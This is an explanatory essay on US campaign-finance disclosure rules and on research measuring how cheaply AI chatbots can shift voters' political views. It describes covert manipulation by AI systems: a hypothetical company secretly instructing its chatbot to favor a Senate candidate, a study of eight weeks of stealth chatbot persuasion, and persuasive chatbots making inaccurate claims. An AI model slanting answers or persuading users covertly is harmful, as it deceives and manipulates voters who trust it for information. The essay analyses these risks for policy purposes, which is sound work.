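# Campaign disclosure rules triggered by spending, and AI persuasion that costs almost nothing

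## Why campaign disclosure depends on spending

Campaign disclosure laws require people who try to influence an election to identify themselves and, in many cases, to tell a regulator what they spent. In the United States, the main federal statute is the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers. Nearly every disclosure duty under the Act applies only when someone has spent, given or charged more than a set sum. A company that owns a chatbot or a social platform already has an audience and the means to reach it, so it can urge millions of users to vote a certain way, with messages tailored to each of them, for little more than the cost of the computing. Because the company spends so little, it may not have to disclose what it did.

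Voters do ask such systems political questions. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported in May 2026 that tens of millions of Americans were using AI to research candidates and ballot measures. The New Republic magazine described a woman in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot and asked the chatbot Claude whom to vote for. Neither account is evidence that a company tilted the answers.

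### Reports, disclaimers and the basic terms

A disclosure report is a filing with a regulator that records who spent or gave money, how much, and for what. Under the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*, the filer must list the payee, the date, the amount, the purpose, the candidate it supported or opposed, and its running total for that race in that year. In an example from the FEC's *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*, an invented company, Palm Trees, Inc., lists Big Media Co. as its vendor, along with the amount and the purpose, "Television Advertisement". The FEC publishes these filings.

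A disclaimer is a notice on the message itself. According to the FEC's *Making electioneering communications*, television and radio advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election must give the payer's full name and a street address, telephone number or website, and must say whether any candidate authorized them. On television, the written notice must stay on screen for at least four seconds and fill at least four percent of the picture's height. The FEC's sample wording begins "Paid for by John Doe".

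Voters see a disclaimer with the message itself. Reports come later and mostly reach journalists, rival campaigns and regulators, but they include the amount spent, which a disclaimer does not. Both formats are designed for purchases. A company that delivers its own message through its own product has no outside vendor to list as the payee, and it is unclear what it would write after "Paid for by".

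Four legal terms decide which rules apply.

A *contribution* is money or anything else of value that someone gives to influence a federal election. For example, a supporter might send a Senate candidate $500 or lend the campaign an office rent-free.

An *expenditure* is a payment, or anything else of value, that someone uses for the same purpose. For example, a neighborhood club makes an expenditure when it pays a printer for leaflets urging people to vote for her.

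*Express advocacy* means words that can only be read as urging a vote for or against a named candidate. For example, "Vote for Jones" qualifies, but "Jones voted to close the hospital" ordinarily does not.

An *independent expenditure* is spending on express advocacy that the spender has not coordinated with a campaign. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures as a political party committee* gives the same definition. For example, a union makes an independent expenditure when it buys a radio spot that urges listeners to vote against Jones and never discusses the spot with Jones's opponent.

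The FEC (2026) noted in an April article on voluntary filing that the first two definitions generally cover loans, advances, goods and services as well as cash. Free help can therefore count if someone can put a value on it. The test for express advocacy is similarly objective. The FEC considers how a reasonable person would understand the message, regardless of the author's intent, so a company's private hopes for an election do not turn a neutral-sounding answer into express advocacy.

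### The federal thresholds

The main federal triggers, meaning the facts that make a duty apply, are these:

| Activity | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures by anyone other than a political committee | More than $250 in a calendar year on one election | Quarterly report |
| The same, up to the 20th day before the election | $10,000 or more | Report within 48 hours |
| The same, after the 20th day but more than 24 hours before the election | $1,000 or more | Report within 24 hours |
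| Electioneering communications (broadcast, cable and satellite only) | More than $10,000 in a calendar year | Report within 24 hours |
| Political committee status | More than $1,000 in contributions or expenditures in a calendar year, and a major purpose of electing candidates | Registration within 10 days, then regular reports |
| Corporate contribution to a candidate | No minimum | Prohibited |

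The first three rows follow the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*. For the two fast reports, spenders add up their costs race by race, so an advertisement for a Senate candidate counts together with one against his opponent, but not with one in a House race. Signed contracts count as well as completed payments, and each further $10,000, or each further $1,000 in the final weeks, requires a new report. The deadline runs from when the message reaches the public, regardless of the invoice date, but a report is due only if spending reaches the relevant threshold. Any serious campaign of bought advertising passes $250 almost immediately, while whether a chatbot campaign does depends on which costs are counted.

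*Electioneering communications* are advertisements that name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and that at least 50,000 people in the relevant district or state can receive. They need not contain express advocacy, so the category includes advertisements that attack a candidate but stop just short of asking for a vote. It covers only broadcast, cable and satellite, so a chatbot's answer falls outside it however many people read it. The $10,000 threshold counts the direct costs of producing or airing the advertisement, which the FEC defines as costs that a vendor charges, such as studio rental, staff salaries and airtime. The FEC's *Electioneering communications periods* confirms the sum and the 24-hour deadline for 2026.

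Audience size does matter elsewhere in the rules, though unevenly. The FEC regulates certain mass messages as "public communications." According to the FEC's *Independent Expenditures & Pre-Election Communications* (2024), a mailing counts if it includes more than 500 substantially similar pieces sent within 30 days, while an internet message counts only if someone paid to place it on another person's website.

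Political committee status brings the heaviest duties, because a committee must keep reporting its finances for as long as it exists. The FEC's 2004 notice *Political committee status* observed that the definitions in the statute and regulations "depend solely on the dollar amount" of yearly contributions and expenditures. Since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has read them more narrowly. The FEC's *Supplemental E&J on political committee status* (2007) explains that, for messages made independently of a candidate, only payments for express advocacy count toward the $1,000 threshold, and that the organization's "major purpose" must be the nomination or election of a federal candidate. The FEC determines major purpose case by case, by comparing an organization's campaign work with everything else it does. Very extensive campaign spending can satisfy this test, but a large software company that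 earns its revenue from subscriptions would probably not meet it, even after spending many times the amount that would make a small advocacy group a political committee.

The last row of the table bans an act instead of requiring a report of it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *11 CFR § 114.2* (2021) bars "any corporation whatever" from making a contribution in connection with a federal election, and sets no minimum amount. FEC rules also bar campaigns from accepting such contributions. Corporations may still make independent expenditures of any size, and the FEC allows them to fund super PACs, which are political committees that spend only independently of candidates. A corporation may also pay the running costs of its own political committee. So a company can lawfully spend $1 million urging people to vote for a candidate, but it cannot give that candidate's campaign a free service worth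 $50. Coordinating with the campaign can make the same message unlawful, because a coordinated message can count as an in-kind contribution.

### Why money became the trigger

In 1971, it made sense to base disclosure on spending. Groups had to buy airtime, newspaper space, printing or postage to reach a mass audience, so how much a group spent was a fair indication of how many people it reached. The Supreme Court similarly observed in *Buckley v. Valeo*, its 1976 ruling on the Federal Election Campaign Act, that practically every way of communicating with a mass public costs money, even handbills.

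That remained true on the internet for anyone who did not own a platform. *Political Finance in the Digital Age* (2024), published by the intergovernmental body International IDEA, reports that in the 2020 presidential race Joe Biden's campaign spent about $192 million on Facebook and Google advertisements, and Donald Trump's about $268 million. Facebook Inc. also appears in the data as one of the largest political advertisers of the cycle, with $37 million of advertisements on Facebook itself. A platform can evidently put a price on its own space when it books a message as an advertisement, but there is no such price when it delivers the message another way, such as in a notice to users or a chatbot's answers.

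Payments also leave records. A broadcaster that sells a thirty-second spot has an invoice and a bank entry, which an investigator can compare with what the buyer reported. Persuasion leaves no comparable record, so a regulator that tried to measure it would have to judge what a message meant and how strongly it affected people. Those are uncomfortable judgments for a government agency to make under a constitution that protects political speech. An agency that counts dollars avoids most of them, though someone still has to decide whether an advertisement amounts to express advocacy.

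A spending threshold exempts small speakers. Someone who spends $60 on yard signs files nothing, and neither does a retired teacher who writes to everyone she knows. A trigger that counted only readers could require paperwork from a private citizen with no budget or lawyer whose post happened to spread overnight. But a spending threshold also exempts a company with a hundred million users if its costs stay low enough, and in 1971 lawmakers had little reason to plan for such a speaker.

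### What disclosure is for

In *Buckley*, the Court also set out the standard purposes of disclosure: to inform voters, deter corruption, and gather the records regulators need to enforce the other limits.

Campaign disclosure serves three purposes. The first is to inform voters. International IDEA argues that voters make better decisions when they know who funds an advertisement, what interest the funder has, and how much the funder is spending. For example, listeners discount a claim about drug prices when they learn that a drug company paid for it. The second purpose is to expose corruption. A candidate who owes a victory to a hidden backer can return the favor in office, and disclosure helps journalists and opponents notice. The third is to enforce contribution rules. Without a record of who gave what, nobody could check whether a donor had exceeded the legal limit or whether a corporation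 had given at all. FEC staff routinely review campaigns' filings and flag excessive contributions.

None of these purposes is strictly about cost. A voter who asks a chatbot about two candidates has the same reason to know that its owner wants one of them to win, whether the owner spent ten million dollars or a few hundred. A candidate's gratitude presumably depends on how much the help was worth to the campaign, which can be far more than it cost the helper. Even the limits on contributions, which are set in dollars, extend to "anything of value". Spending has served as a proxy, and it was a good one as long as cost and reach rose together.

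There is a serious argument for keeping spending as the trigger even where it has become a weaker proxy for influence. Disclosure takes time and legal advice, and it can expose unpopular speakers to harassment. A rule that applied without any spending would cover people who had only said what they think, and American courts have closely scrutinized disclosure duties that fall on speakers who spend little or nothing. An alternative trigger would have to identify powerful speakers by something other than money, clearly enough that ordinary citizens could tell in advance that the rule did not apply to them.

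### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC needs four commissioners to hold meetings, approve enforcement actions or issue advisory opinions, its formal answers to people who ask whether a planned activity is lawful. It has lacked four since May 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, attributed the loss of a quorum to two Republican resignations and President Trump's firing of the Democratic commissioner Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left five months later to run for Congress, and only two commissioners remained, the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which called this the agency's longest period without a quorum in half a century.

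The reporting duties stayed in force throughout. Campaigns and outside spenders kept filing, and FEC staff kept publishing the filings and asking about missing data. But everything that needs a vote of the commissioners stopped. More than 300 enforcement matters piled up, and about a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Dozens will probably be dismissed, according to the Times.

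The gap covered most of the 2026 midterm campaign, when members of Congress were starting to ask the agency about chatbots. Lawler (2026), in *Lawler, Gottheimer Urge Federal Agencies to Coordinate Against AI Threats*, announced a July letter in which two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, urged the FEC and three other federal bodies to learn how the major AI companies test their models for political bias. Staff could read the letter and talk to the companies, but a chatbot owner could not have obtained an advisory opinion on whether its own plans would count as an expenditure. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* reported that by October the commission still had just two members.

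On December 1, 2026, the Senate Rules Committee voted along party lines to advance two Republican FEC nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). As of December 7, the full Senate planned to vote that evening, and confirmation looked likely. Confirming both would give the commission exactly four members, two from each party. Because enforcement takes four votes, any one member could then block a case.

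## What it costs to persuade voters with a chatbot

Whether a spending threshold catches a chatbot campaign depends on how much persuasion that amount of money buys. If $250 of computing changes two or three people's minds, voters lose little when nobody reports it. But if it changes hundreds, a company that files nothing can do what used to require a substantial advertising budget. Experiments since 2024 make a rough estimate possible.

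### How far one conversation moves voters

Hause Lin, a computational social scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues ran an experiment on the 2024 presidential election and published it in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the vote, asked how likely each was to choose Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Each exchanged three rounds of messages with it, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences.

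The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). (One of the researchers told Polskie Radio that the Trump chatbot's effect was 2.3 points.) The larger effect is about four times that of video ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Effects also reached double digits in Massachusetts, on a ballot initiative to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump and Harris long before, so a little-known Senate candidate might be easier to promote.

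A shift on a preference scale may not change a vote, since someone who goes from 20 to 24 out of 100 still prefers the same candidate. David Rand, a senior author, estimated that about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention, and about one in 10 in Canada and Poland, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* gives the Canadian figures as one in 11 for the chatbot that supported Mark Carney and one in 13 for the one that supported Pierre Poilievre. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but that estimate comes from real campaigns, in which people ignore much of what they see.

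About a third of the American effect remained a month later. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested persuasion on policy questions instead of candidates. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, the systems that chatbots run on, about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average, or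 about nine minutes.

Across conditions, opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model wrote. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added about 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a starting effect of 10.6 points for leading models, so even a hundredfold increase would raise the effect by less than a third. Post-training, the further adjustment of a model after its initial training, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but post-trained differently by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also took a small, freely available model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least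 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

Personal data added little. When the researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, or trained them on details such as age and party, the persuasive effect rose by 0.43 points from a base of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Chatbot owners know a great deal about their users, but this evidence suggests they can persuade more by controlling the model's training and instructions than by using that data.

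The most effective instruction in the British experiments was to supply facts and evidence. It produced a 10.6-point effect, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the models less accurate: a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time under that instruction and 78 percent under the others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining every effective technique would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with nearly 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be the reason people were persuaded, because when the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

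Newer models have outperformed campaign advertisements in the same kind of test. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In one comparison, chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Instructing the models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT models considerably less so, so the British result may not hold for every model. A model declined to argue for its assigned side only once in thousands of conversations.

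### Getting voters into the conversation

A campaign cannot assign voters to talk with its chatbot the way researchers can in an experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, since a voter must receive a message before accepting it. They measured each step separately and combined the results into a cost per persuaded voter.

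Two survey experiments with about 10,400 people measured acceptance. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for it. Both the chat and the video raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human. The second experiment covered two more issues and compared the chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Again, the chatbot had no consistent advantage.

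For reception, the researchers tried to recruit voters in three ways:

- They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations. With about five cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68.
- They offered people $1 to take part. Advertisements and gift cards came to about $264 for 102 conversations, or $2.64 each with computing.
- They estimated that a conversation with someone from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, would cost $2.39.

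If 5 voters in 100 stay persuaded, these prices come to $74, $53 and $48 per persuaded voter. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the paper's final range as $48 to $75. None of the three methods reaches many people cheaply. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults might yield 57,000 votes.

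Chen and colleagues estimated that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, but that figure is uncertain. They assumed that a campaign would use YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip, at $50 per thousand views. They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect in a survey experiment would carry over to real life, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. One percent of a 5-point effect is one voter in 2,000, and 2,000 views cost $100. The median answer, 14 percent, would reduce the cost to about $7. They applied no such discount to the chatbot, although they acknowledged that people who chat for pay may be easier to persuade. Their evidence therefore does not establish that switching to chatbots would save a campaign money, but it indicates that most of the money would go toward getting voters' attention, which accounted for nearly 99 percent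 of the chatbot's $3.68 cost.

### What an owner does not pay for

All these estimates use the same formula:

**Cost per changed preference = (cost of a conversation + cost of recruiting the voter into it) ÷ share of voters moved**

For the first Meta campaign, that is ($0.05 + $3.63) ÷ 0.05, or about $74. A company that owns a popular chatbot doesn't need to recruit people with ads. Its users have already opened the app, perhaps for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet, and some of them go on to ask about an election. The company spent money to attract them when it was building its business, but reaching them with a political message costs almost nothing extra. If recruitment costs nothing and everything else stays the same, the cost falls from $74 to $1.

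| Who is persuading | Computing per conversation | Recruitment per conversation | Voters moved | Cost per changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, Meta advertisements | $0.05 | $3.63 | 5 in 100 | $74 |
| Campaign, with a $1 payment | $0.05 | $2.59 | 5 in 100 | $53 |
| Chatbot owner, same chatbot | $0.05 | $0 | 5 in 100 | $1 |
| Chatbot owner, cheaper computing and weaker effect | $0.01 | $0 | 3 in 100 | $0.33 |

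The last row describes an invented company, the *example company*, which owns a chatbot with tens of millions of American users. Before a close Senate election, its executives decide they want one candidate to win. They have no contact with her campaign, buy no advertising and announce nothing. An engineer adds an instruction for the chatbot to favor her whenever politics comes up.

One cent per conversation is an assumption. The five cents that Chen and colleagues reported was the price of using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for conversations in which the chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words. A company that runs its own model could pay less, because it avoids another firm's profit margin and can choose a small model. But newer chatbots write more, about 750 words in a typical conversation in the 2025 tests of later models. Drafting a dozen replies and sending only the most persuasive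 would also multiply the cost.

The assumed rate of 3 voters in 100 changing their preference is slightly below Rand's estimate for the presidential experiment. It is the rate after subtracting voters who moved the other way. Each conversation is also assumed to be with a different person who can vote in the race.

On these assumptions, $250 buys 25,000 conversations and changes 750 preferences. The $10,000 that would require a 48-hour report from an ordinary independent spender buys a million conversations and changes 30,000. Other assumptions give quite different totals:

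| Computing per conversation | Voters moved | Changed preferences for $250 | Changed preferences for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1 in 100 | 250 | 10,000 |
| 1 cent | 3 in 100 | 750 | 30,000 |
| 1 cent | 10 in 100 | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| 5 cents | 1 in 100 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 5 cents | 3 in 100 | 150 | 6,000 |
| 5 cents | 10 in 100 | 500 | 20,000 |

If computing cost five cents per voter and only one voter in 1,000 changed preference, each change would cost $50, and the chatbot's owner would have little advantage over a campaign. That would require costs at the high end and an effect far smaller than any in the survey experiments.

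The company would probably run out of voters to reach before it ran out of money. Only a state's residents can vote in its Senate race. If the company had 50 million American users spread evenly across the country, a state with 3 percent of the population would have 1.5 million of them. To reach a million different voters, the chatbot would need to discuss politics with two-thirds of its users there. Reaching 25,000 would take about one user in 60, which is much more plausible in the weeks before an election.

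### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The survey experiments pay people to discuss politics, so they don't measure how often anyone would do so unprompted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they built. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, let them get used to the chatbot for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

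Three groups used chatbots from August 5 to September 28, 2026. In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

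Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If participants' answers on a $1,500 monthly payment had been votes in a referendum, the hidden campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

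The hidden campaign failed mostly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the home screen, but by the end 40 percent still had not seen any mention of the subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly argues that, in mass persuasion generally, the number of people a message reaches varies far more than its power to persuade each of them, so reach can matter more.

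These results would change the cost estimate for the example company. Suppose hidden persuasion changes the preference of one user in 100 over eight weeks. The policy came up in an average of two to three conversations per participant, so at one cent per conversation the company would pay roughly $2 to $3 per changed preference. But the researchers also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week on any subject. Counting 80 conversations per participant would raise the cost to $80. The company would have provided most of those conversations anyway, so the lower figure better reflects the added cost of the political instruction.

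Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. That may be too reassuring about elections. The example company's chatbot can wait for users to ask about the race rather than bring up a candidate in a chat about gardening. In a side experiment closer to this situation, the same researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to give a balanced view or to present social media more favorably. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, nearly half the effect of the open argument about basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers can evidently work on people who raise the subject themselves. How many users will ask about a given Senate race is unknown, and the main experiment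 ended five weeks before the midterm elections, when interest was probably still growing.

For the example company, 3 in 100 is a plausible figure for users who ask about the election but far too high for its users as a whole. It could be too high even for those who ask, because voters also hear from the other candidate, the news and their friends. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters can also ignore a source they dislike. No experiment has yet measured how a biased chatbot performs against a rival with the opposite bias.

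Fading effects are less of a problem for a chatbot's owner than for a campaign. If two-thirds of the effect disappears within a month, only about 10,000 of the 30,000 changed preferences remain by election day. A campaign would have to pay for each voter's attention again, but the owner can wait until the final week or repeat each conversation for another cent.

A company that slants its chatbot's answers could easily lose more revenue from cancelled subscriptions than it spends on computing. At an assumed price of $20 a month, 500 cancellations would cost it $10,000 in monthly revenue. That risk should deter a company that expects users to find out, but it is a much weaker deterrent if users cannot tell a slanted answer from an honest one.

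### The cost of building the chatbot

The one-cent figure is a *marginal cost*, the cost of one more conversation. It leaves out the fixed cost of building the model, which is far larger but does not rise with each conversation. The example company built its chatbot to sell subscriptions and would have done so without an election, so arguably none of the fixed cost belongs to the political effort.

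Someone could reasonably assign part of the company's development spending to each conversation. Suppose the company spends $1 billion a year on development and its chatbot holds 10 billion conversations. Each conversation's share would be ten cents, raising its cost from one cent to 11. The company would then reach $250 after about 2,300 conversations instead of 25,000, and $10,000 after about 91,000 instead of a million.

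The political instruction has a small fixed cost. Velez and colleagues tested theirs repeatedly, including by replaying real conversations to see how often the chatbot would raise the subject. Paying an engineer for a few days of similar work would cost more than $250 before any voter asked a question, but spread across a million conversations, it would add little to the cost of each one.

A third approach would be to value the help at what a campaign would have to pay for it, regardless of the company's costs. At the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues spent to recruit one person through Meta into a conversation, 68 conversations would be worth $250. A million conversations would cost $10,000 counting only computing, $110,000 with a share of development included, and nearly $3.7 million at the price a campaign would pay.

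## The FEC's internet rules, applied to a company's own chatbot

The example company could spend $1 million on computing without having to tell its users that it favors a candidate. On the internet, the FEC generally requires disclaimers only when someone pays to put a message on another person's property. The FEC wrote that rule in 2006, when it was mainly worried about burdening bloggers. It has since expanded the places the rule covers but kept the payment requirement.

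### How the 2006 rule came about

The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 introduced the term "public communication" for the mass messages that several of its restrictions cover. The definition includes broadcast, cable and satellite communications, newspapers, magazines, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and any other "general public political advertising". The FEC's first regulation defining the term left out the internet, so an internet message could not count as a coordinated communication, however closely a campaign had worked on it.

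Christopher Shays and Martin Meehan, two House members who had sponsored the Act, sued. In *Shays v. FEC* (2004), a federal district court held that some internet messages were clearly political advertising and told the FEC to determine which ones. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2005.

The FEC then proposed to cover only paid advertisements on other people's websites. It received more than 800 comments, most of which asked for little or no regulation. The final rule took effect in May 2006 and covered messages placed "for a fee" on another person's website, including banners, pop-ups, videos and paid search results. It set no minimum fee. It did not cover blogs, emails or anything a speaker posts on their own website, including videos the speaker paid a production company to make.

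The FEC (2006) relied heavily on the word "advertising" in explaining the rule. Someone else usually owns the media on Congress's list, so a speaker has to pay the owner for each message. A person who writes on their own website pays no such fee, and the FEC compared that person to a speaker on a soapbox in a public square. It added that people see a website only if they go looking for it, and that it had no evidence of internet activity corrupting candidates. Some commenters also feared that people without lawyers would stop writing about politics to avoid breaking a rule by accident.

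Some commenters warned that corporations and unions could coordinate with candidates online in ways the law prohibited elsewhere. Several groups asked for a broader definition of "public communication" for parties, corporations and unions than for individuals. The FEC replied that Congress had defined the term by medium, so the same definition had to apply to every speaker.

That reasoning fits a chatbot owner poorly. The FEC contrasted advertisers, who pay to reach an established audience in someone else's forum, with speakers, who have to build an audience in their own. The example company owns its forum and already has tens of millions of users there. They do seek out its answers, but they want information and have no reason to expect an endorsement. The FEC also exempted most political email partly because sending thousands of messages costs almost nothing. The company's chatbot can now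 send messages just as cheaply, and it has far more readers than any mailing list had in 2006.

### The 2022 rule and paid promotion

By the 2010s, much political advertising had moved from websites to apps and social media. The FEC began reconsidering its disclaimer rules in 2011 and approved new ones on December 1, 2022 (FEC, *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers*, 2022). Since March 2023, the definition has also covered messages placed for a fee on another person's device, app or advertising platform.

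The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of "Public Communication"* (2022) mentions Siri and Alexa among the technologies that had spread since 2006, so a paid advertisement inside a chatbot can be a public communication. According to the law firm blog Political Law Briefing, if the full disclaimer would take up more than 25 percent of an advertisement, the payer may instead give a recognizable abbreviation of its name and a link to the rest.

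The FEC kept both earlier conditions, that a message be placed for a fee and on someone else's property. One commenter had proposed requiring a disclaimer whenever someone paid to produce a message, even if posting it was free, but the FEC did not adopt this. If a campaign pays the example company to have its chatbot end certain answers with "Vote for Jones", the campaign has bought a public communication and must identify itself. If the company adds the same sentence for its own reasons, it has not paid anyone to place the message and needs no disclaimer.

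The FEC would probably treat a company that runs its chatbot on rented servers as if it were posting on its own website, though its rules do not say so. In 2006, it treated bloggers on free hosting services that way. One could argue from the literal wording that the company does pay a fee, since many AI companies rent computers from cloud providers and a chatbot's answer appears on the user's phone, which is another person's digital device. But a cloud provider sells computing and does not supply the audience, and the user charges nothing to display the answer.

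The first draft of the 2022 rule would have gone further and covered messages "promoted for a fee". The FEC released it days before a planned vote, without the usual public comment period, and withdrew it after criticism, according to Axios' *FEC scales back digital ad transparency rule after backlash* (2022). The commissioners then passed the narrower rule and asked for comments on promotion separately. The FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2022) described three situations that the new phrase might cover:

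- Someone pays a person to republish a political message on a third party's platform.
- Someone pays the platform itself to "boost" the message.
- Someone pays a person to create a message that then appears on a third party's platform.

The Institute for Free Speech, which generally opposes campaign speech regulation, objected that the draft left important terms undefined. Its *FEC Draft Rule on Internet Communications Disclaimers Needs More Work* (2022) predicted a rush of requests for advisory opinions or, worse, complaints about speech the FEC had never meant to regulate. Keating (2023), writing for the group in *Comments to the FEC in Regards to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, called the wording "impermissibly vague". Communications Daily (2023) reported that the group also argued that the change substantively expanded the law, unlike replacing references to fax machines.

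Lee Goodman, a former FEC commissioner, gave a more specific example in the Washington Examiner's *FEC seeks 'biggest expansion' of internet regulation*. If a nonprofit posts a free video on YouTube and its employees spend their working hours sharing it, would their salaries be a fee for promotion? Goodman and Andrew Woodson made a similar objection to the FEC on behalf of the conservative group Citizens United, according to *Wiley Submits Internet Rule Comments to FEC on behalf of Citizens United*. Woodson is apparently the same lawyer whose nomination to the FEC is now before the Senate.

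The Campaign Legal Center argued in *CLC Files Comment on Federal Election Commission's Technological Modernization Rulemaking* (2023) that political committees often pay influencers and platforms to promote content, and that the FEC should make clear that these messages need disclaimers.

The FEC's final rule adopted the phrase "promoted for a fee" but limited it to cases where someone pays a website, device, application or advertising platform to increase a message's circulation, prominence or availability. An influencer paid by a campaign to post on their own account still needs no disclaimer, as Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported from the draft. The FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024) set March 1, 2024, as the effective date. *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025), from the law firm Covington,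 described the change as clarifying how the rules treat social media.

Goodman's nonprofit resembles the example company, which pays an engineer to make a candidate more prominent in its own product. A broader rule might have treated the engineer's salary as a fee for promotion, but the final rule does not, because the company pays no outside platform.

### Unpaid activity by individuals and small companies

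The FEC also exempts some internet activity from the definitions of contribution and expenditure, which affect what must be reported. Section 100.94 of its regulations, in the eCFR's *Exceptions to Contributions*, covers individuals and groups of individuals who try to influence a federal election online without pay. Their time and their use of equipment are not contributions, no matter who owns the equipment. Section 100.155 makes the same exception for expenditures.

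The exemption applies even when the person coordinates with a candidate. A volunteer can run a fan site on a borrowed laptop, with daily advice from the campaign, and nobody has to report the value of the help. The exemption does not cover an advertisement that costs more than a nominal fee, an email list bought or rented at a political committee's direction, or any purchased list that goes to a committee.

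Paragraph (d) extends the exemption to a corporation that is wholly owned by individuals, engages primarily in internet activities, and does not get a substantial portion of its revenue from anything else. The FEC added this paragraph for bloggers who incorporate to protect themselves from lawsuits. One blogger had testified that somebody threatened to sue him every month.

The largest AI companies don't meet the ownership condition. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are publicly traded, and institutions hold many of their shares. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

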